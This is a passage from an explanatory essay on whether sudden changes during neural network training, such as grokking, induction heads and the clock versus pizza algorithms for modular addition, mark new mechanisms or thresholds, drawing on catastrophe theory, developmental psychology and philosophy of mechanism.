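The same change can also seem to happen at different times in different parts of a network. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), when networks learn modular addition, the last layer's weights usually look organised before the vectors that represent the input numbers settle into their final arrangement. A researcher who tracks the last layer will therefore usually date the solution earlier than one who tracks the input vectors.

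The interval between checkpoints also limits how finely a change can be resolved, as it did in the Pythia run. Even with a checkpoint at every training step, every curve changes discretely, so the word "jump" is useful only for changes that are large compared with the typical change in one step.

### The size of the system

A strict phase transition requires an infinitely large system, but a small calculation shows what the idea means for finite networks. In the theory of Lavie and colleagues, the probability of an attention pattern is proportional to e raised to minus its cost, and the cost grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose that two patterns have costs that differ by n·d, where n is the size of the system and d is the difference per unit of size. The probability of the cheaper pattern is then

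1/(1 + e^(−nd)).

As more data shifts d from negative to positive, the second pattern replaces the first. Its probability rises from 10% to 90% as d increases by 4.4/n, which is 0.44 for n = 10 and 0.0044 for n = 1,000. The change is smooth at every finite size, but the range of d over which it happens shrinks towards zero as n grows, whereas in a crossover it would stay wide.

One network of one size therefore can't show whether a change is a phase transition. Lavie and colleagues point out that even precise scaling laws for training times, like those Muşat and colleagues found for induction heads, are compatible with both a true transition and a crossover.

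Networks can also be scaled up in several ways, by increasing the width, the number of layers, the sequence length or the amount of data, while the task stays fixed or grows too. A network that adds numbers modulo 59 therefore belongs to many possible series of growing networks, and the change might sharpen along some of them and stay smooth along others. Deciding whether the change is a phase transition requires specifying a series of networks, since a single trained network is not enough. Whether the change sharpens along that series is then a matter of fact.

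### Two algorithms or one

All these choices affect whether a change looks sudden, but whether it produces a new mechanism depends on when we consider two networks to compute an answer in the same way. This is hard to decide even for modular addition, which researchers have studied in more detail than almost any other task.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many placed the numbers around circles, like the networks Nanda and colleagues studied. But the researchers found two different ways of getting from the circles to the answer.

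The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described, adds angles. On a clock face with 12 numbers, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The pairs 0 and 1, 6 and 7, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 on the clock, so their midpoints lie on the line at 15 degrees. The network finds the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

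The logits that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where p is 59 in their networks and k is the frequency of the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the 12-number example with k = 1, it is 0.97 for 0 and 1, and 0.26 for 10 and 3. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, it is zero, because the midpoint is the centre itself, which lies on every line.

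The algorithms therefore fail differently. With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with errors concentrated at particular differences between a and b. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six. A clock network reached 100% with three circles.

They then trained separate networks while varying one design setting, the attention rate, in small steps from 0 to 1. At 0, the attention layer gives every token the same fixed weight. At 1, it works normally, and values in between mix the two. At a width of 128, the networks used the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a sharp change between them. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. Every network in the comparison had perfect accuracy on new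 pairs, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the change.

The apparent internal reorganization across this series of networks depends on several choices about how to describe them. To separate the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's logit depends on the difference between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. They give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizza networks but drew the boundary at 0.6. They also suspect that networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles using the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm. If so, the share of clock circles could rise steadily while the label changes once. The comparison also leaves out networks that did not arrange their numbers in circles, about two-thirds of the one-layer networks they trained.

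Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at the inputs to the hidden units, one frequency at a time. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same filled disc, which is what the pizza algorithm predicts. They also proved that the ring of points the clock algorithm requires can't arise if each unit's input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b whose phases follow the same distribution. Their experiments with many networks suggest that this condition nearly always holds. They conclude that the pure clock does not occur naturally.

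Zhong and colleagues looked mostly at how the outputs respond to the inputs and found a difference, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at an intermediate stage and found none. These measurements are compatible. The disagreement is about which one should decide whether two networks use the same algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract level at which both networks do the same thing. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and the two groups have only one number in common.

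A prime p such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the networks use approximate groups instead. Each hidden unit responds when the answer is in a set of numbers that lie close together when counting around the circle in steps of a certain size, which depends on the unit's frequency. Together, units with different frequencies narrow the possibilities to one answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. According to their formula, when p = 59, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. For p = 5,900, eight are enough.

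To test the description, they replaced the units in networks of one to four layers with fitted waves, and the networks usually kept their accuracy. They compare the result to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list. On this view, changing the attention rate in Zhong and colleagues' experiment changes the implementation but not the algorithm.

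Some sharp differences remain at a more abstract level of description. McCracken and colleagues found that the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no trained input vectors, learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (29 for p = 59). Adding a layer or trained input vectors reduces this to a handful. They don't know why, and they say the networks may learn something significantly different that nobody has noticed yet.

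### When a circuit counts as present

The ambiguity of the word "circuit" adds to the difficulty. McCracken and colleagues complain that it can refer to anything from a few units to nearly the whole network. A commenter on *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* raised a related problem. They said grokking suggests that training can strengthen a generalizing subnetwork continuously, and that it was unclear at what point the subnetwork is "implemented", as opposed to "more or less strongly weighted".

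The authors replied that a subnetwork's strength can grow steadily even when its effect on the computation does not. They left open whether the continuous picture contradicts the idea of phase transitions, and suggested that induction heads are a more typical case than grokking. Their reply explains how a steady cause can have a sudden effect, but it doesn't give the date the commenter asked for.

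The earlier example of two competing circuits shows why there may be no single step at which a circuit is implemented. The general circuit favoured the right answer from the first step. From step 220, it would have given the right answer a probability of 90% if the memorizing circuit had been deleted. At step 500, it began to determine the whole network's answer. Each step correctly answers a more specific question, but "when was it implemented?" could mean any of the three.

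In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argued that conventions, which depend partly on what researchers want to explain, help determine where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same kind. The clock and the pizza are a good example. Researchers need to tell them apart to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because only the pizza fails on nearly opposite numbers. But they can treat the two as the same when predicting how many frequencies a network will need for a larger p.

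In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism by checking that changing the part changes the behaviour and that changing the behaviour changes the part. Researchers choose which behaviour to explain according to their interests, but they need experiments to find the parts that produce it.

### Relative but not arbitrary

The same reply applies to the sceptic's claim that no summary is better than any other. Only some variables predict what a network will do next on runs that weren't used to select them, and only some can be manipulated to change the result. When Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, they recovered most of the later performance. A variable made by relabelling the loss with the time at which it occurred could not be used for either prediction or intervention.

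Some variables come from the structure of the problem rather than the researcher's preference. Lavie and colleagues, for instance, derived their two order parameters from the symmetry of the copying task instead of searching for a quantity that jumped.

The learning coefficient, which *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* recommends, is another attempt to find a summary that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices. It measures how fast the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. Suppose the loss is w² for a single weight w. The range of weights with a loss below 0.01 has a width of 0.2, and the range with a loss below 0.0001 has a width of 0.02, which is ten times smaller. If the loss is w⁴, the widths are 0.63 and 0.2, so the range becomes only about three times smaller. In general, the width is proportional to the allowed loss raised to a power, and that power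 is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Measuring the weight in different units would change the widths but not the learning coefficient.

This coefficient avoids the dependence on units that made raw distances between weights unreliable, but two different networks can have the same coefficient. Researchers estimate it by sampling nearby weights, and the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and are sometimes negative, which makes no sense for a measure of complexity. The theory behind it applies to minima of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one.

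The reply refutes the claim that all summaries are equally good, so the sceptic's conclusion does not follow. But it doesn't always identify one best summary. The fitted waves of McCracken and colleagues and the single-circle test of Zhong and colleagues both hold up under intervention, yet they support opposite answers about whether two networks use the same algorithm.

Intervention also can't determine which scale to plot a quantity on. For a fixed set of competitors, the score, the weight and 1/w are functions of one another, so an experiment that sets one sets all three. Yet the same change in the head can look sudden on one scale and gradual on another. Other considerations can help with the choice. The network adds up the logits of different circuits, so the logit scale is the natural one for comparing their contributions. A head's output is proportional to its attention weights, so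 the weight is the natural scale for measuring its effect. Another proposal is to prefer the description that most compresses the record of a run.

In the head trained through softmax, the weight w changes suddenly, but 1/w makes the timing predictable long in advance. These descriptions seem to conflict only if "sudden" means both fast and unforeseeable. A change is foreseeable if a quantity measurable beforehand, with a rule fixed on other runs, gives the right time, regardless of how the change is later plotted. Howe's previous-token heads passed that test on one kind of data but gave false alarms on another.

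## What the distinction could pick out

If one person thinks a new mechanism has formed and another thinks an old quantity has crossed a threshold, they must disagree about some property of the change. Five properties are plausible candidates: how fast it happened, whether the network has a better short description afterwards, whether the change passed through an instability, whether its parts sped one another up, and whether an observer could have predicted when it would happen. These properties don't always occur together.

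### Speed

Speed is the everyday meaning of "emergence", but it doesn't separate new mechanisms from old ones.

| | New mechanism | Same mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Networks that counted single symbols begin to count pairs, as a form of induction head appears | A deep linear network's strength for one pattern bursts upward after a long wait |
| Gradual | Networks that memorize Markov chains move from recognizing them by single symbols to recognizing them by pairs | A softmax head that estimates a cut-off applies its rule more and more sharply |

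Gibson and colleagues found both changes in the left column in the same kind of network on the same task. The deep linear network is the most debatable entry. It multiplies its input by the same chain of matrices throughout training, but someone who counts a pattern as absent until its strength is noticeable would move this case to the left column. That disagreement would be about the word "new", since both sides accept that the burst was fast.

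Krakauer and colleagues give a similar example from ordinary software. A program may fail until its author writes the last control loop and then work perfectly, but they don't regard this jump in performance as emergence.

### A better short description

Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence requires coarse-grained variables, a few quantities that summarise many smaller ones and are enough to predict what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts a flow from bulk quantities such as pressure, without the position and momentum of each molecule. They list five signs of emergence (scaling, criticality, compression, novel bases and generalization) and apply the word when at least some of them hold. Only criticality involves a rapid change, so emergence need not be abrupt.

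Krakauer and colleagues also want evidence that a trained network uses the compact variables. Their example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which would be a compact model of the data that appeared without any jump as scale increased. But a later study described this model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

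The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this idea its best-known form in "Real Patterns" (1991). He argued that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, even if that description includes a list of corrections. In one of his examples, a picture of black and white bars, chance has flipped some of the dots. The corrections take up about 8% of the length of the full list if 1% of the dots are flipped, 47% if 10% are, and 81% if 25% are. At 50% the pattern has gone. Dennett accepted that two observers could reasonably prefer different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate.

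Compression therefore comes in degrees, which makes it hard to use for telling when a new mechanism appeared. In one modular addition task with 113 numbers, 8,938 pairs were left out of training. If a network's answers to those pairs are random, listing them takes 6.8 bits each. If the network follows the addition rule on some of the pairs, we can state the rule and list only the exceptions.

| Share of new pairs answered correctly | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
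|---|---|
| 1% (chance) | 61,000 |
| 10% | 59,000 |
| 50% | 39,000 |
| 90% | 10,300 |
| 99% | 1,300 |
| 100% | 0 |

Nothing in the right-hand column marks the point at which the network starts to "have" the rule. The date also depends on whether we describe the network's answers or its internal computation. The answers became easy to summarise when accuracy jumped, but the five key frequencies had become a better summary of the computation thousands of epochs earlier.

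The test works better as a comparison of the network before and after. The softmax head that sharpens slowly follows a rule with two numbers throughout, so it doesn't need a new description, but the grokked network does. A new description isn't always shorter. The networks that moved gradually from single symbols to pairs changed strategy, and their new description is more accurate but longer, because storing a chain's pair probabilities for k symbols takes about k² numbers instead of about k.

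### Instability

Developmental psychologists had a similar dispute about children. In a conservation test, an experimenter pours liquid into a glass of a different width and asks whether the amount has changed. Younger children usually say the glass with the higher level holds more. Jean Piaget thought they reach the right answer through a transition between stages. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, recount Brainerd's 1978 objection that the claim of a discontinuity is untestable because nobody can distinguish a discontinuity from a fast continuous change.

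The best answer to Brainerd was to look for other signs. Van der Maas and Molenaar proposed a set of them in 1992, based on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of smooth systems that can jump. A later chapter by van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, explains the model behind them, called the cusp. The behaviour X settles where

X³ − aX − b = 0,

and a and b are conditions that vary smoothly. If a is negative, each value of b has one solution. If a is positive, a range of values of b has three, two stable and one unstable between them. For a = 3, this range runs from b = −2 to b = 2.

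| b | X with a = −0.1, in either direction | X with a = 3, b rising | X with a = 3, b falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.42 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −0.97 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

With a = −0.1, X rises ten times as fast as b near the middle, but it passes through every intermediate value and follows the same path back when b decreases. With a = 3, X stays low until b reaches 2, where the low state disappears and X jumps from −1 to 2. When b decreases again, X stays high until b reaches −2. This difference between the two thresholds is called hysteresis, and a steep readout of a steadily changing quantity cannot produce it.

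The 1995 chapter lists eight such signs, called catastrophe flags. Four concern the scores themselves: a sudden jump, scores that fall into two groups, an empty region between the groups, and unusually large variation near the transition. Two more, hysteresis and divergence, require changing the conditions. Divergence means that almost identical starting points lead to different outcomes. The last two signs are that reactions to small disturbances become stronger and that they last longer. Van der Maas and Molenaar concede that some flags are stronger evidence than others. A jump or a split into two groups could also come from fast continuous growth, while hysteresis and divergence are specific to models like the cusp.

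The researchers tested 101 children on a computer version of the conservation task in 11 sessions over seven months. Scores rose sharply in 24 children, and a single step fit their scores better than a smooth sixth-degree curve. However, they had chosen these children for their sharp increases and lined up their scores at the jump, which makes a step more likely to fit.

### The same tests on neural networks

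Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, used tests from catastrophe theory to look for stage transitions in a neural network. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was a common name for neural network models of the mind.) The network learned to predict which way a balance scale would tip when different numbers of weights were placed at different distances from the centre. Raijmakers and colleagues found no evidence of stage transitions and concluded that such networks could not reproduce the evidence found in children.

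Thirteen years later, Schapiro and McClelland challenged that conclusion in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*. They compared a network with 314 children whom Jansen and van der Maas had tested on the balance scale. In one part of that test, the difference in distance between the two sides grew step by step and then shrank. Seven children showed hysteresis, meaning they began to take distance into account at a large difference and stopped at a smaller one. Another 26 began and did not stop, and 11 switched both ways at the same difference. In a control test that changed only the shade of the weights, no children showed hysteresis, but nine still showed a sudden jump.

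Schapiro and McClelland's network learned through small weight changes, but they added random variation to its processing and let it keep adapting to its own answers during the test. It reproduced the flags found in the children, although a few children changed more than the network typically did. Schapiro and McClelland took this as support for the view that the children's transition is usually continuous.

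The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The cusp equation is smooth, so small weight changes don't rule out an instability. A network that learns from its own answers may also have two temporarily stable ways of responding, because each answer makes the same answer more likely next time. The simulation undermines the inference from flags to a switch between discrete rules, but it does not show that the network had no instability.

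Raijmakers and Molenaar found clear instabilities in a different kind of network, in which units that represent categories excite and inhibit one another. As they gradually changed the range of the inhibitory connections, stable patterns of activity among these units appeared and disappeared at definite points. Depending on the range, either one unit or several represented each category. They used this to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued that a learner can acquire more powerful concepts only if something adds to its resources. Here a gradual change in an existing parameter was enough to produce a different kind of behaviour. But the researchers changed that parameter themselves, so the result doesn't show that learning would take a network through the same points.

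Modern experiments have found some of the flags. The 64 runs that Gibson and colleagues trained on 94 chains split into two groups. Ungrokking is weak evidence of hysteresis, because networks that already had the general circuit kept much of their accuracy on datasets less than half the size that a fresh network needed. A fresh network has not yet memorized its data, though, so a proper test would start one series of runs from the memorizing solution and another from the general one, and change the dataset size in both directions.

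Slow learning can also look like hysteresis. Suppose x follows a changing condition b at the rate dx/dt = b − x. If b rises at a steady rate r, x lags behind it by r and crosses zero when b = r. If b falls at the same rate, x crosses zero when b = −r. The gap between these thresholds is 2r, so it shrinks to zero as b changes more slowly. In the cusp with a = 3, a gap of 4 remains however slowly b changes, as long as random disturbances are small.

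A long plateau followed by a burst does not require two stable states. In the earlier toy network with strength ab and a penalty on large weights, every positive starting weight leads to the same final strength if P, the amount of data, is above 1. A third weight changes this. The cost is then P(1 − abc)²/2 + (a² + b² + c²)/2, where a, b and c are the weights. If all three start at the same value w, then

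dw/dt = w(P·w(1 − w³) − 1).

The −1 dominates close to zero, so the untrained state is stable for every P. At P = 10, weights that start just below 0.100 shrink to zero, and weights that start just above it grow to 0.964. Once the network has learned the solution, it keeps it until P drops below about 2.1. One extra factor therefore makes the untrained state stable instead of unstable, so the network can settle in either of two states, and the threshold for losing the solution differs from the threshold for learning it.

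### Feedback

The two readings also differ on whether a component's own growth rate changed or only its visible effect did. For a single component, the answer depends on the scale, since exponential growth is steady on a logarithmic axis but accelerates on a linear one.

The question is better defined with two components, because we can ask whether A, at a given strength, grows faster when B is further along. Rescaling A doesn't change the answer, since it multiplies A's growth rate by the same factor in both cases. In Reddy's equations, the growth rate of the matching score is proportional to the first layer's attention weight. This weight rises from 11% at the start to 86% by time 100, so the same training signal then makes the matching score grow almost eight times as fast.

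Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments are good evidence of feedback between the parts of an induction circuit. Levi and colleagues' linear model clearly has no such feedback, because the error in each independent direction shrinks at its own fixed rate, regardless of the others.

Feedback and instability don't always occur together. Zhao sketches networks in which some variables settle quickly while others drift slowly. The cusp can work like this, with b rising at a constant rate and X following. At b = 2, X loses its low state and jumps, but b keeps rising at the same rate. A researcher who tracked only b would see steady growth, while one who tracked only X would see an old state disappear. Conversely, the two-weight toy network has strong feedback but only one possible outcome when the starting weights are positive.

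Strong feedback also doesn't prove that a mechanism is new, as the deep linear network shows. Feedback explains why growth is uneven, but we still need another test for whether the result is a new way of computing the answer.

### Forewarning

Someone who knew every weight and every future batch could in principle calculate when any change would happen. Advance warning is therefore a useful test only for an observer with realistic limits, who has chosen a measure using earlier runs, can detect only strengths above some minimum, and doesn't know which batches will come next.

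How much better measurements help depends on how the component grows. Suppose its strength reaches 1 either by doubling every 100 steps or by growing from zero at a constant rate over 1,000 steps.

| Smallest strength the observer can detect | Warning with doubling | Warning with steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 332 steps | 900 steps |
| 0.01 | 664 steps | 990 steps |
| 0.001 | 997 steps | 999 steps |

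With doubling, each tenfold improvement in sensitivity gives another 332 steps of warning.

If chance triggers the change, we could predict only how likely it is to happen by a given step, even with a perfect understanding of the network's current state. With a one in 1,000 chance at each step, half the runs would change by step 693, but a tenth would change by step 105 and another tenth only after step 2,300.

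Slower recovery from small disturbances sometimes warns that a system is close to instability. In the cusp with a = 3, X recovers at the rate 3X² − 3, which falls from 6 at b = 0 to 1.2 at b = 1.9 and 0.35 at b = 1.99, just before the jump. But if random disturbances in the same system are large enough to move X into the other state as soon as that state becomes the preferred one, X switches at about b = 0, where recovery is still fast and there is no warning.

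Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings in real networks is retrospective. They regard prospective forecasting of broader, safety-relevant capabilities as underdeveloped. Howe's forecasts of induction are a partial exception, though they included false alarms.

Researchers can also successfully forecast a capability without any internal measure. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tuned small models on a task, so that the capability appeared in weaker models than usual. They used the way this shift varied with the amount of fine-tuning data to predict whether the capability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. Such a prediction is useful, but it does not show whether the capability rests on a new mechanism.

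### Two definitions from 2026

Zhao separates two ideas that the word "emergence" often combines. He averages a score over a set of questions for each model in a series, where the models differ in size, training time or something else. The score is an "emergence candidate" if its curve is smooth for every finite model but approaches a curve with a sharp change. The definition includes the series, the questions and the scoring rule, but does not cover the network's internals.

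His second idea, "mechanistic emergence", does. The series must contain an internal mechanism that approaches a limiting form, the score must depend on that mechanism, and the limiting form must be "qualitatively different" from the small-scale one. As evidence, he wants a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, experiments in which deleting it removes the ability and transplanting it restores the ability, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold.

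Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" much more broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour, internal representations or other properties, which need not be discontinuous or happen at the same time. This definition suits a survey because it covers cases like grokking, where behaviour jumps while its mechanism grows gradually. But it also covers changes in behaviour alone. The change in the linear model's accuracy could count as a phase transition, while Zhao would want evidence of a different mechanism before calling it mechanistic emergence.

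Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) give an earlier, different definition in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. It requires nonlinear improvement on a task, simultaneous improvement on several tasks, and a learned structure in the data that explains both. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties fit which nouns. Once the models had learned these two structures, performance on several narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

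| Definition | Must the improvement be abrupt? | Must something change inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer and colleagues | No | Yes, the network must form compact variables |
| Lubana and colleagues | It must be nonlinear | Yes, the model must learn a structure in the data |
| Zhao, emergence candidate | Only in the limit | No |
| Zhao, mechanistic emergence | No | Yes, the mechanism must differ in quality |
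| Barez and colleagues, phase transition | No | No, a shift in behaviour is enough |

Lubana and colleagues' requirement that several tasks improve together is useful. If a scoring rule creates a jump in one task, there is no particular reason for tasks with other scoring rules to jump at the same point, whereas a shared structure would affect them all. But the requirement excludes any circuit that serves only one task, such as the one found in networks trained only on modular addition, which is among the best-understood new mechanisms in the field.

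Neither 2026 definition explains what makes a difference "qualitative". Zhao's definition of mechanistic emergence depends entirely on that word, but his four kinds of evidence can show that a circuit produces an ability without showing that the circuit differs in kind from what preceded it. Differences in kind can be hard to judge even when researchers have a formula for each algorithm, as they do for the clock and pizza algorithms.

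### Where the tests agree

The table below applies the five tests to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Fast? | New short description? | Two stable states? | Feedback? | Forewarning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit in small transformers | Yes | Yes | Depends on the task | Yes | Sometimes, with false alarms |
| Grokking in modular addition | Depends on the time axis | Yes | Some evidence | Not established | Yes, with hindsight |
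| Gradual change between memorizing circuits | No | New but longer | No sign | Not established | Not established |
| Linear model that groks | Only on a logarithmic axis | No | No | No | Yes, from a formula |
| Softmax copying as the dataset grows | Yes | Yes | Yes, in theory | Does not apply to finished networks | Not from smaller datasets |

The tests agree most in the extreme cases. The linear model fails the tests of description, instability and feedback, and a formula predicts its delay, so almost any reading of the distinction classes it as thresholded readout. The induction circuit is the strongest case for a new mechanism. Speed and feedback often go together because feedback produces bursts, but feedback can also produce a gentle rise, as in a two-layer linear network. Forewarning correlates least with the other tests because it depends as much on the observer's instruments as on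 the network.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Some researchers conclude that we should give up the dichotomy. Schapiro and McClelland argue that in children, small changes in an underlying quantity can produce behaviour that looks like a change of rule, and that sensitivity to a new factor is graded instead of present or absent. For networks, this continuous view suggests replacing the question "new mechanism or threshold?" with measurements of how many bits a description saves, how strongly the parts affect one another's growth, how far apart the outcomes lie and how much warning there was. Hybrid networks support this view. Some of Varma and colleagues' networks settled at intermediate accuracy, and networks near the boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms may use both.

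The best reply is that a difference of degree in one quantity can produce a difference of kind in another. In the cusp, a can rise smoothly through zero, but the maximum number of stable states jumps from one to two. Adding a third weight to the toy network has a similar effect. When repeated runs end in two separate groups, as Gibson and colleagues' did, an average over the runs would describe almost none of them. A profile of graded measurements would still have to include the fact that there were two outcomes.

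Noise weakens the reply. At b = 0 in the cusp, the barrier between the two stable states is a²/4 high, which is 2.25 at a = 3 but only 0.0025 at a = 0.1. When the barrier is low, random variation in training would move a network back and forth between the two states, making them indistinguishable from one broad state. So although the equation gives an exact number of states, how much that number matters in a training run is again a matter of degree.

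The reply also covers only some of the cases that people want to call new mechanisms. The networks that gradually changed how they recognized memorized chains ended up with a different strategy but showed no sign of a choice between two stable states. A defender of the dichotomy could call that change mere growth, although the network's method changed, or call it a new mechanism and give up instability as the test. The second option seems better to us, because researchers can test whether a network computes its answer differently without settling whether it had to cross an unstable point to get there, and vice versa.
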